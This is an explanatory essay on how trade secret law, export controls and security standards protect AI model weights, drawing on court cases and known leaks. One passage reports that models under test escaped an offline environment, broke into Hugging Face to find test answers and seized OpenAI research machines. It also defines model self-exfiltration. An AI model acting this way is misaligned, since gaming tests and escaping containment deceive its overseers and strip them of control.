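# How trade secret law, export controls and security standards protect AI model weights

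## What model weights are and which rules bear on their theft

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts with random weights and automatically adjusts them, a little at a time over an enormous quantity of text, so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. When training ends, the developer (the company that trained the model) saves the weights as a set of files. Anyone with those files, the model's architecture (the plan of the calculation) and enough computing power can run the model.

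Some developers publish their model weights and others keep them private. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 are closed-weight models, so customers send requests to a server and get answers back without receiving the files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes several options between full secrecy and full publication. The same company may use more than one approach. OpenAI, for instance, published two open-weight models in August 2025. Theft is a problem only for closed weights, because anyone can already download open ones.

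### Why anyone would steal them

Model weights attract thieves because they cost far more to make than to copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, described the files as the point where all of a developer's spending on computing power, data and research comes together. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The cost of the most expensive training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, according to a chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* that runs to July 2026.

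Even that leaves out most of the cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs that produced released models. Much of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The final runs' share was also small at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax (about 23 per cent) and Z.ai (about 12 per cent). Spending has since risen sharply. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, though that figure covers more than training.

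Copying the weights is easy by comparison. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in about four and a half hours. The size helps the defender a little, since a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than the theft of an email. To use the files, the thief needs computing power, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture. RAND thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief may be able to work it out from the structure of the files.

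Stealing the weights gives a thief only part of what the developer knows. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the weights from the techniques and design knowledge behind them. The weight files reveal some of those techniques, but much of the rest is in code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories. A thief can therefore run the stolen model but may still struggle to build its successor. Protection efforts concentrate on weights because a developer can keep a few files on guarded servers but can't do the same with what its staff remember.

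### How it differs from stealing a machine

Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights out of the systems meant to hold them. Unlike the victim of a stolen machine, the owner still has the weights and can keep running the model for its customers.

The owner of stolen weights may never find out about the theft. RAND reports that most "advanced persistent threats" (long, well-resourced intrusions, often by states) go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the great majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but this is only weak evidence that none has happened.

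Leaks are better documented. RAND cites two irreversible ones, of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and of a model from the French developer Mistral in early 2024, but it is confident in only one case that a leading model was lost. Both leaks seem to have come from someone authorized to hold the files rather than from a break-in.

The owner also cannot get the weights back. A court can order a defendant to delete its copy, and hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take down public copies. These measures stop casual users, but a determined person can still look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere, and the owner cannot know how many copies exist.

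### Who might take them

The possible takers want different things, and the law can reach some of them much more easily than others.

A rival developer wants a competitive product without paying for the research. If it does business in the owner's country, a court can reach its offices and revenue there. Instead of copying the weights, it can use distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that in September 2026 three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) said six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation copies a model's abilities without taking its weights, so rules written about taking files are hard to apply to it.

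Criminal groups want money, from a buyer or from the victim. In October 2026 criminals twice broke into Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) lists billing records, access credentials, datasets and "other AI-related data" among the losses, and does not mention weights. The second intrusion came through a cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' development machines. A developer that places its weights with outside hosts therefore also depends on the security of those hosts' suppliers.

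An employee may already have access to the weights. RAND's experts disagreed on many points, but they generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. Outsiders may also work through an insider. RAND's list of 38 attack methods includes bribery, extortion and getting one's own candidate hired.

States have the most resources and the least to fear from a foreign court. RAND judged eight of its 38 attack methods probably infeasible for ordinary criminals and other weaker attackers but feasible for the best-equipped operations, which are mostly run by states. Because attackers' capabilities differ this much, RAND grades defences on five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker. It also warns that developers have a much harder time where their own country's intelligence services regularly operate against domestic targets.

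The remaining candidate is the model itself. "Self-exfiltration" means that a model copies itself out of its developer's control or arranges to keep running somewhere else. Recent events at OpenAI have made this less hypothetical. In July 2026 the company was running cybersecurity tests on several models, mainly an internal research model, in environments that should have had no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models reached the internet through a service for installing software packages, broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to their test questions, and gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's own research machines. An alert on 19 July led to the discovery, although one internal team had seen warning signs in late May. OpenAI's account mentions stolen credentials and private data but no stolen weights.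 The company still tightened access to weights afterwards. Because a model is not a legal person, nobody can sue or prosecute it, and any liability must fall on a company or a human being.

### Two kinds of loss

The developer's own loss is commercial. It paid for a model that nobody else had, and now somebody else has it.

Theft can also harm people other than the developer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many of the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests are in the weights. A person who holds the files can remove those safeguards with further training. The result resembles an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, except that closed models are on average more capable. The thief also lacks some of a legitimate developer's reasons for caution, such as a reputation to protect and customers to keep.

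*AI Security Priorities* suggests that theft by an adversary could also erase "potentially years" of a nation's technological lead. That may be an overestimate, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than one year ahead of the best open ones. An adversary willing to wait could therefore download a comparable model for free. A loss of years is more plausible if the stolen model is unreleased and well ahead of anything on the market.

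One of these losses can be large when the other is small. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model and quietly uses it for hacking, the developer might not lose any customers, while a rival that uses a stolen model to undersell the developer could cost it a lot of money without endangering anyone. RAND notes that companies have always had a commercial reason to secure their models, and that public safety is an additional, more recent reason. A developer that spends only what its own losses justify does not account for public safety.

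### Three bodies of rules

Patents and copyright are poorly suited to protecting model weights. A patent covers an invention, which a particular list of numbers is not, and it requires the inventor to publish how the invention works. Copyright protects what human authors create, and numbers set by an automatic procedure probably do not qualify.

Developers rely on secrecy instead. *Into Uncharted Waters* (Kilic, 2024) notes that companies often protect the source code, algorithms and datasets of AI systems as trade secrets, and weights are a natural addition. Trade secret law gives the owner of valuable secret information a remedy against people who take it wrongfully. In the United States, owners sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), and federal prosecutors bring criminal cases under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 (EEA).

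Export controls require a sender to get a licence before certain technology goes to a foreign country or a foreign person. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), issues the licences.

Security standards describe how well a developer should guard model weights. Some are only promises that a company has published, but Article 55(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to protect those models from theft. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an accompanying Code of Practice specifies access controls, encryption, protection against insiders, simulated attacks and measures against self-exfiltration.

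Four questions bring out how differently the three work.

| | Trade secret law | Export controls | Security standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Anyone who wrongfully takes, discloses or uses the secret | Anyone who sends or releases controlled technology, including the developer | The developer, if a law, contract or promise makes the standard binding |
| What event triggers it? | Wrongful taking, disclosure or use | An export, or a release to a foreign person | Holding a model that the standard covers |
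| Does it act before or after the loss? | Mostly after | Before (the licence), with penalties after | Before |
| Who enforces it? | The owner in a civil court; federal prosecutors | BIS, and prosecutors in criminal cases | A regulator, where the standard is law; otherwise customers or nobody |

The timing row is a simplification. Trade secret law acts mostly after a theft, but it protects only owners who took reasonable measures to keep the information secret, so it may influence what a careful developer does years before any theft.

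Export controls do act in advance, but on a somewhat different problem. In January 2025 BIS added the weights of the most advanced closed models to its control list as ECCN 4E091, an entry it has since removed. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) stresses that the government still had the underlying legal powers after it backed away from that rule. In 2026 a government letter required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. A requirement like that governs where the developer may send its models, but it doesn't address theft, since a thief will not apply for a licence.

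Security standards deal with theft most directly, but they may not bind anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitment. It also found that the slowest improvements, such as securing buildings and the hardware supply chain, would probably take years. A developer that wants those defences has to start paying for them long before it knows whether anyone will attack, because spending after the weights are stolen is too late. It therefore matters which of trade secret law, export controls and security standards changes what a developer does before any theft occurs.

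## When model weights count as a trade secret

Trade secrets are not registered, so a developer learns whether its weights qualify only after a theft, when it sues and a judge or jury examines how it kept the files. The law protects the weights only if they already met the legal definition of a trade secret when the thief copied them.

### The definition, applied to weights

Section 1839(3) of Title 18, in the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), defines a trade secret for both the DTSA and the EEA. The definition covers nearly any kind of business or technical information that meets two conditions. The owner must have "taken reasonable measures to keep such information secret", and the information must have "independent economic value, actual or potential" because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily ascertain it by proper means.

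Weights easily qualify as information under the DTSA, which covers programs, codes and compilations, including those stored electronically. Mayer Brown's *The Rise of Trade Secret Litigation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the DTSA, unlike copyright law, does not require a human creator. *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), a post on the legal blog Written Description, says weights can "potentially" be trade secrets. That caution seems right, because the other elements of a trade secret depend on the model and on what its developer did.

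The economic value requirement is easy to meet. Sprankling's *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* explains that the information need only give a more than trivial advantage over others. The Iowa Supreme Court asked whether the information would be useful to a competitor and would take cost, time and effort to duplicate. A frontier model easily meets this test. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* cites a reported development cost of more than $2 billion for ChatGPT-5.

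The value must also be "independent", a requirement that mattered in the 2025 case NRA Group v. Durenleau. An employee of a debt-collection firm had emailed out a spreadsheet of company passwords. According to *Trade Secrets Year in Review*, a survey of the year's rulings by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, the Third Circuit held that the passwords were not trade secrets. They were valuable only as a barrier to other information, and the firm solved its problem by changing them. By that reasoning, the password to a server that holds model weights is probably not a trade secret either. Weights are also just numbers, but they are valuable in themselves because they produce the model's output, and a developer can't make a stolen copy useless by changing the original.

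The weights' value must also come from secrecy. An open-weight model may be very useful, but its owner gets no advantage from secrecy because the weights are public. An ageing closed model is a harder case, because a rival gains little by running it once free models perform as well. Its owner can still argue that the weights qualify, since the statute counts "potential" value and the files may still reveal some of the developer's techniques, but that argument is weaker than it would have been at the model's release.

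Until 2016, secrecy under the statute depended on whether "the public" knew the information. Congress replaced "the public" with people who can obtain economic value from the information. For weights, that mainly means rival developers and companies that could host the model. Most members of the public couldn't run a frontier model anyway, so the fact that they don't have the weights is little evidence of secrecy.

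Sprankling reports that most courts decide whether information is readily ascertainable by asking how much time, effort and expense a person would need to acquire or reproduce it. A rival that trains its own model starts from different random numbers and ends with different weights, even if the two models are equally good. Customers of a hosted model have no weight files to examine. Selling a product puts its secrets at greater risk. In ams-OSRAM v. Renesas, another 2025 ruling, a competitor could have reverse-engineered a light sensor in about a week, and the Federal Circuit held that the secret became accessible as soon as the sensor was publicly available. A developer that installs its weights on phones or customers' own machines is closer to the position of the sensor's seller, although encryption may help.

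The requirement that a secret not be "readily ascertainable" could become harder to satisfy. Sprankling expects courts eventually to judge this by what AI systems can do, rather than what people can do. If an AI agent could easily recover the weights from a device, every model sold on such devices might lose protection, unless courts treated the agent's method as improper.

The European and Chinese definitions are similar. Article 2 of the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known or readily accessible in the circles that normally deal with it, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that the person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to protect. China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law protects commercial information that the public does not know, that has commercial value, and for which the holder has taken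 "corresponding" confidentiality measures. The burden of proof differs more. An American plaintiff must prove that the information is a trade secret. In China, since 2019, a holder that offers preliminary evidence of its confidentiality measures and of an infringement can shift the burden to the accused, who must then show that the information is not a trade secret.

### Why the law does not ask for perfect security

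A developer is most likely to have trouble with the requirement to take reasonable measures to keep the weights secret. The DTSA does not say which measures are reasonable, so the answer comes from cases, including two decided under state law before the DTSA was enacted.

In *E.I. duPont deNemours Co. v. Christopher*, Judge Goldberg (1970) held that trade secret owners do not have to guard against "the unanticipated, the undetectable, or the unpreventable methods of espionage". In March 1969, two photographers in Beaumont, Texas, had flown over a methanol plant that DuPont was building and taken sixteen pictures for a client they refused to name. The plant had no roof yet, so a skilled person could have worked out DuPont's secret process from the pictures. The photographers argued that they had not trespassed or broken any confidence. Goldberg ruled that their method was still improper, and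 that DuPont did not have to put a costly temporary roof over the site to keep its rights. He wrote that the law might require ordinary fences and roofs, but that "an impenetrable fortress is an unreasonable requirement".

Unlike DuPont, whose exposure was unusual and brief, Rockwell, a maker of printing presses, had loose habits for years. It kept the drawings for its replacement parts in a vault, checked identification, and had its 200 engineers sign confidentiality agreements. But the engineers could make copies, and so could the outside machine shops that manufactured the parts. Rockwell let the shops keep the drawings after a job, and even let unsuccessful bidders keep them. Tens of thousands of copies were in circulation. Rockwell sued a competitor, DEV Industries, which had 100 of its drawings, but the trial court threw the case out because Rockwell had not tried hard enough to keep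 them secret.

The appeal court reversed that decision in 1991, in an opinion by Judge Richard Posner that WIPO, the World Intellectual Property Organization, reproduces in full. Rockwell could have done more, but Posner asked whether the extra security would have been worth the cost, including indirect costs. If Rockwell had banned copying, its engineers would have had to share a single drawing, and the machine shops could hardly have made the parts. He concluded that "perfect security is not optimum security". Because the balance between costs and benefits differs from case to case, he thought a judge should decide the question without a trial only in extreme cases.

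Posner also explained why the law requires precautions. If the owner guarded the secret well, the defendant probably didn't get it by honest means. Spending on protection is also evidence that the secret is worth something. An owner who has let the information become freely available should not collect damages from someone who could have obtained it lawfully from somebody else.

Under cost-benefit reasoning, the owner of a modest secret can skip expensive precautions, but a frontier developer has less room to do so. If losing a model would cost its developer $1 billion, a control that lowers the chance of theft by one percentage point is worth $10 million on average. A developer that declined to spend $1 million on that control would struggle to argue that its measures were reasonable. Posner did not believe anyone could do this calculation precisely, but it is fairly clear that more protection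 is reasonable to expect when the weights are more valuable.

### What courts accept

Courts have accepted fairly ordinary precautions. Mayer Brown lists confidentiality agreements, staff training, security restrictions and exit interviews as typical. For AI models, *A Practical Guide to Protecting AI Models with Trade Secrets* (Ghiam and Pauling, 2025) recommends limiting access to people whose jobs require it, encrypting files, marking material as confidential, and using tools that flag suspicious access. It also suggests watermarking a model so its owner can trace leaked copies. These are practitioners' recommendations, and a court might not require all of them.

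Two 2025 appeals that Greenberg Traurig collected give some idea of the minimum protection a trade secret needs. In Samuel Sherbrooke Corporate v. Mayer, an insurance company sued over pricing software, and the only protections it cited were the confidentiality and invention clauses in its employment contracts. The Fourth Circuit found these sufficient for the case to go forward. In Snyder v. Beam Technologies, a man emailed a list of more than 40,000 insurance brokers to colleagues at his new employer. He had no confidentiality agreement with them, set no password and did not mark the list as confidential. He later told the chief executive that he had shared it on purpose. The Tenth Circuit ruled against him.

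These two decisions can be reconciled. The Fourth Circuit asked only whether the company's allegations, if true, could amount to reasonable measures, while the Tenth Circuit looked at the evidence of such measures, and there was almost none. Other owners who lost had made similarly little effort. In Fail-Safe v. A.O. Smith, described in HuffPost's *Trade Secrets May Be Lost*, the plaintiff took no protective measures before sharing information with a business partner. EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, reports that in January 2026 a federal court dismissed a claim against OpenAI by a user who had developed her supposed secrets in conversations with ChatGPT and had not alleged any measures to protect them.

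Valuable information does not qualify as a trade secret if its owner fails to protect it adequately. Steinmeyer (2019), in *Even if Secret, Information Will Not Qualify as a Trade Secret*, describes an Illinois maker of grinding wheels that lost its case for this reason, even though its information was sensitive and valuable enough to qualify.

The cases that small companies won should give a frontier developer little comfort. Which measures are reasonable depends on a company's size, sophistication and industry, as Mayer Brown notes, and practices that a company adopted before it used AI may no longer be enough. A defendant would compare the developer with its closest rivals. If the developer had published a promise to protect its weights in a certain way and broken it, the defendant would surely raise that too.

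### Three developers after a state theft

A foreign intelligence service might copy a developer's weights and pass them to a company in its own country. If the developer sued the company, it could argue that the weights were never a trade secret because the developer guarded them badly. No court appears to have decided such a case, but older decisions allow a reasonable guess about how three kinds of developer would do.

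One developer relies on contracts and passwords. Every employee has signed a confidentiality agreement, but hundreds of them can download the weights, and nobody records who does. After Sherbrooke, the developer's lawsuit would probably survive an early motion to dismiss, but a trial would be riskier. The defendant would argue that access limits and logs cost little compared with a frontier model, and Posner's reasoning supports that argument. The developer could answer that Rockwell also let copies circulate widely and still deserved a trial, and that a determined state would have got through better defences anyway. The second answer is limited, because the missing controls would also have protected the weights from employees and ordinary criminals. The developer might keep its rights, but that would depend on a jury. Without access records, it would also struggle to show that the defendant's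 copy came from a theft.

Another developer has strong controls against criminals but knows that a well-resourced state could defeat them. Of the three, it has the best case that its measures are reasonable. Protection against the most capable states is very expensive and can slow down research, and Goldberg's opinion does not require owners to stop spying that they cannot prevent. However, AI developers now have reason to expect espionage, whereas DuPont had no particular reason to expect spying from the air. Goldberg did write of spying that could not reasonably be "anticipated or prevented", which could cover spying that owners expect but cannot prevent at a reasonable cost.

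The method of attack may matter more than who the attacker is. If the intelligence service used a previously unknown flaw in the developer's hardware, the developer probably keeps its trade secret rights. But the developer can't use the government's involvement as an excuse if the service got in by sending an ordinary phishing email to an employee whose account had no second login check. More attacks will also count as preventable as defences get cheaper.

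The last developer gives its weights to cloud companies, which run the model for customers. Sharing the weights does not by itself end trade secret protection. Rockwell gave its drawings to machine shops that needed them for their work, and Posner held that disclosing a secret to a limited number of outsiders for a particular purpose obliges them to keep it confidential. The statute counts someone with a licence in the secret as an owner, so a cloud company might have a claim of its own.

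The developer would therefore keep its trade secret rights after a theft from one of those cloud companies if it had chosen its partners with some care and bound them to confidentiality. Rockwell considered a machine shop's ethical standards before hiring it. A developer would presumably need to check its partner's security too, because a trustworthy host can still have weak defences. Without a confidentiality agreement, the developer's claim could fail for much the same reason as the plaintiff's in Fail-Safe.

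In all three cases, the theft alone does not end the weights' secrecy. An intelligence service that keeps the weights to itself, or shares them with one company, has no reason to let the rest of the industry have them. A thief who publishes the weights harms the owner's legal position much more.

### When a leak ends the secret

The leading case on internet leaks is about DVDs. The film industry scrambled its discs with a system called CSS and required manufacturers that licensed it to keep it confidential. In October 1999, a program that unlocked the discs, DeCSS, appeared online. Film industry lawyers sent 66 letters in November demanding its removal, and about 25 of the sites complied. By the time the licensing body sued at the end of December, at least 118 web pages in 11 countries hosted or linked to DeCSS. Some programmers handed out copies at the courthouse in protest.

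A trial judge ordered the defendants to stop posting the program because he feared that refusing would encourage thieves to publish secrets as fast and as widely as they could. The appeals court set the order aside in *DVD Copy Control Ass'n Inc. v. Bunner* (Premo, 2004). By the time of the lawsuit, the people most interested in the program could already get it, so an order against posting it could no longer protect a secret. There was also no evidence that the program was still secret when the appealing defendant, Andrew Bunner, put it on his website. Bunner would not have been liable for repeating what was already generally known, even if he had heard that somebody else obtained it improperly.

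Posting a trade secret online does not always destroy it. Premo wrote that a secret may survive if the posting is "sufficiently obscure or transient or otherwise limited" that potential competitors do not learn of it. The person who first took the secret may also owe damages after everyone else is free to use it, but the owner can collect only if that person can be found and has money. The ruling concerned a preliminary order under California law and did not finally decide whether CSS was still a trade secret.

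Under this rule, a developer whose weights leak has very little time to act. The secret probably survives if the developer finds the files on an obscure server and has them removed before anyone else downloads them, but probably not once copies are spreading through a file-sharing network. Few people own the hardware to run a very large model, but that makes no difference, because those few are the competitors whose knowledge counts. Posner observed in Rockwell that publishing one document does not end the secrecy of another, so a developer that loses one model's weights still has its trade secrets in unreleased models and in any training methods the files do not reveal.

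Meta and Mistral have both had to respond to leaks of their model weights. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The models were soon available from several sources, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process but defended the way it released the models.

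Meta also used copyright claims to ask websites to remove copies. In a notice dated 20 March to the code-hosting site GitHub, Meta (2023) claimed copyright in LLaMA and did not mention trade secrets. GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories. On 31 March someone sent a counter-notice to GitHub (2023) denying that the removed material infringed any copyright. Meta's choice is understandable because American law gives copyright owners, but not trade secret owners, a standard procedure for getting material taken down. However, the procedure depends on a copyright claim, and copyright may well not cover weights.

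If Meta had sued over a trade secret instead, it would have faced questions about its own precautions. In a June 2023 letter, two US senators wrote that its vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal" (quoted in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). By 20 March, the models had also been circulating for more than two weeks, which on Premo's reasoning was probably too late for an order against further copying.

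Mistral reacted more casually when one of its models leaked. In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that he did not demand its removal and suggested only that the poster "might consider attribution". The leaked copy carried a watermark, a precaution that would have helped Mistral in court. But Mensch also called it an old model that Mistral had "distributed quite openly", and a defendant accused of misusing it could cite that remark as strong evidence that it was not a trade secret.

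The leaked model was also a retrained version of Meta's Llama 2, whose weights were already public, and this complicates any trade secret claim. According to Greenberg Traurig, the metals distributor in Double Eagle Alloys v. Hooper lost partly because it had not separated its own specifications from nearly identical ones that others already had. A developer that builds on an open model would likewise need to show which parts of the result are its own.

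### Saying exactly what the secret is

A plaintiff must eventually tell the court what its trade secret is. Otherwise, the defendant cannot answer the accusation, and the court cannot decide whether the information was valuable or well guarded. How early the plaintiff must do this has been disputed. California's trade secret law requires the plaintiff to identify the secret with "reasonable particularity" before it can demand documents and testimony from the defendant.

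In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held in Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech that the DTSA has no such rule. The trial judge had struck out alleged secrets because Quintara had not described them specifically enough. Gibson Dunn's *Ninth Circuit Issues Important Decision Concerning Identification of Trade Secrets* (2025) explains that the judge was wrong to do this during discovery, the stage when the parties exchange evidence. The ruling helps a developer that has found signs of a break-in but does not yet know everything the intruder took. Trial judges still have "broad discretion" over how the parties disclose secrets during discovery, according to Jenner & Block's *Ninth Circuit Holds DTSA Does Not Require Plaintiffs to Identify Trade Secrets*.

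Courts elsewhere have rejected vaguely described trade secrets at various stages of litigation. In Sysco Machinery v. DCS USA, the Fourth Circuit dismissed a claim so broad that it would have made nearly the plaintiff's whole business a trade secret. The Fifth Circuit rejected a consulting firm's attempt to claim large parts of a client database without separating the public information in it from the rest. According to Mayer Brown, a federal court in Texas has held that labels such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" do not identify a secret without more detail.

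Sysco also shows how developers that want to use copyright as Meta did could lose trade secret protection. The company had registered 23 technical drawings with the US Copyright Office and deposited them without redactions. The court held that this ended any trade secret in the drawings, because the Office had no duty to keep them confidential.

Weights are easier to identify than most trade secrets because the developer can point to particular files and give their cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints computed from the contents). If the defendant's files have the same hashes, they are almost certainly exact copies. But changing even one number in a file completely changes its hash, and further training and quantisation (storing the numbers less precisely, as in the leaked Mistral model) each change a great many. An expert would then have to compare the two sets of weights directly. It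 would help if the developer had kept the original files and dated records of their hashes from before the theft.

A developer may want to add its training methods, data and source code to the claim, particularly if it suspects the thief took them too. Each addition needs its own description and evidence of value. In Versata v. Ford, a jury found that Ford had misappropriated three of four alleged secrets and awarded $22 million. The judge struck the award because Versata had calculated its damages for all four together.

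## What counts as wrongful taking, and whom the law can reach

A developer suing over its weights must prove that they were a trade secret and that the defendant obtained, disclosed or used them wrongfully. It also needs a defendant whom a court can force to pay or obey its orders.

### Misappropriation and improper means

Under the DTSA, a person can misappropriate a trade secret by acquiring, disclosing or using it. Acquisition is wrongful if the person knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained the secret by "improper means". Section 1839 of the U.S. Code (2021) lists these means as theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breaching a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to breach one, and espionage "through electronic or other means". A hacker who copies weights from a developer's server uses improper means, and so does a rival that pays an engineer to copy them.

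The rules on disclosure and use also cover people who did not steal the weights themselves. An engineer or cloud host with permission to hold the files commits misappropriation by passing them on in breach of a duty of secrecy. A company that buys weights from a thief and uses them is liable if it knew or had reason to know they were stolen. Someone who gets a trade secret by accident can also be liable for using it if they learned it was a trade secret before materially changing their position, for instance by building a product on it.

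The accident rule might apply to a model that copied itself onto another company's servers. A model is not a legal person, so perhaps nobody used improper means. But if the company discovered what the files were and kept running them, the developer could argue that the company was knowingly using a secret it had received by accident. No court appears to have considered this.

Trade secret law expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation from improper means. A rival that trains an equally good model from scratch is not liable to the first developer, and someone who lawfully buys a device may generally take it apart to see how it works. It is less clear whether extracting secrets by questioning a hosted model is improper. OpenEvidence v. Pathway, a lawsuit between two medical AI companies, raised that issue.

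Under the federal trade secret chapter, which WIPO reproduces, nobody is liable for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer could therefore give a regulator confidential evidence about an unlawful release, but this immunity would not cover posting it online.

### What a court can order

A court can issue an injunction ordering the defendant to stop running the model and delete its copies. This is powerful against a rival in California, because the court can punish disobedience with fines or jail. But a company in Shenzhen with no American staff, property or customers could ignore the order.

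The developer can also collect money for its actual loss, plus any unjust enrichment (the defendant's gain) not already counted in that loss. Alternatively, under the U.S. Code's *18 U.S.C. § 1836. Civil proceedings*, the court can set damages at a reasonable royalty. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can add exemplary damages of up to twice the original award and make the defendant pay the developer's legal fees.

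For stolen weights, the obvious measure of unjust enrichment is the cost of the training and research the thief avoided. Courts disagree about when an owner can recover these avoided costs. In Syntel v. TriZetto (2023), the Second Circuit threw out a $285 million award because the owner's secrets had kept their value and an injunction already prevented the defendant from using them. Stolen weights may keep much of their value too, since the developer can go on selling access to the model. The developer's argument for avoided costs is stronger if an injunction can't stop the thief, but such a thief is also unlikely to pay a judgment.

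In "extraordinary circumstances", the DTSA lets a judge order federal officers to seize property without warning the person who holds it. The developer must show, among other things, that the person possesses the secret, would evade an ordinary order and would hide or destroy the secret if warned. The court must hold a hearing within seven days unless the people affected agree to another date. Seizure could work against an employee who has the weights on a drive at home and a flight booked for the next day, but not once the files have reached a server abroad, because American officers would have nothing useful to seize.

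### Two federal crimes

The EEA contains two offences. They cover similar acts but require prosecutors to prove different intentions.

| | § 1831, economic espionage | § 1832, theft of trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Required intent | Intending or knowing that the offence will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent | Intending to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intending or knowing that this will injure the owner |
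| Link to commerce | None | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce |
| Maximum for a person, per count | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine | 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine |
| Maximum fine for an organisation | $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater | $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater |

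Both sections cover unauthorised copying, downloading and sending, as well as knowingly receiving or possessing a stolen secret. Attempts and conspiracies are also crimes. An organisation can be fined up to three times the secret's value to it, including the research costs it avoided, so a company that stole a model worth $1 billion to it could face a fine of $3 billion.

Someone who publishes weights on principle is harder to prosecute for either offence, because they may not intend to help a foreign government or make money. Prosecutors could argue under § 1832 that the leaker meant other companies to profit, but they would have to prove that intent.

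Prosecutors often charge people who steal trade secrets under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, or the wire fraud statute (Congressional Research Service, 2024). A hacking charge does not depend on whether the files were a trade secret, so an intruder might go to prison even if the developer loses its own trade secret lawsuit because it failed to take reasonable measures to keep the files secret.

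The EEA also covers some conduct abroad. Under § 1837, it applies if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if someone committed an act "in furtherance of the offense" in the United States. A foreign hacker working from abroad who copies weights from a server in Virginia probably meets the second condition.

In Motorola Solutions v. Hytera (2024), the Seventh Circuit applied § 1837 to civil suits too. Hytera, a Chinese radio manufacturer, had hired three engineers from Motorola's office in Malaysia who brought thousands of confidential documents with them. Hytera used the secrets to make radios that it sold around the world. It promoted those radios at American trade shows, and the court considered that promotion a use of the secrets in the United States. Motorola could therefore recover Hytera's profits from sales in other countries as well, for an award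 of $135.8 million plus $271.6 million in exemplary damages. By the same reasoning, a foreign company that advertised a stolen model to American customers could owe damages for its sales worldwide.

### The Google engineer

No public prosecution has yet involved stolen frontier weights. The closest case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software for its AI data centres. He took designs for the systems that train and run models. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists seven categories of secrets, covering Google's custom AI chips (TPUs), its systems of graphics chips, its networking hardware, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

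From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* put the total at 1,255 documents and roughly 14,000 pages.

Meanwhile, a Chinese startup called Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer, and he later founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. He didn't tell Google about either. In December 2023, while he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building on three days so that he would appear to be at work.

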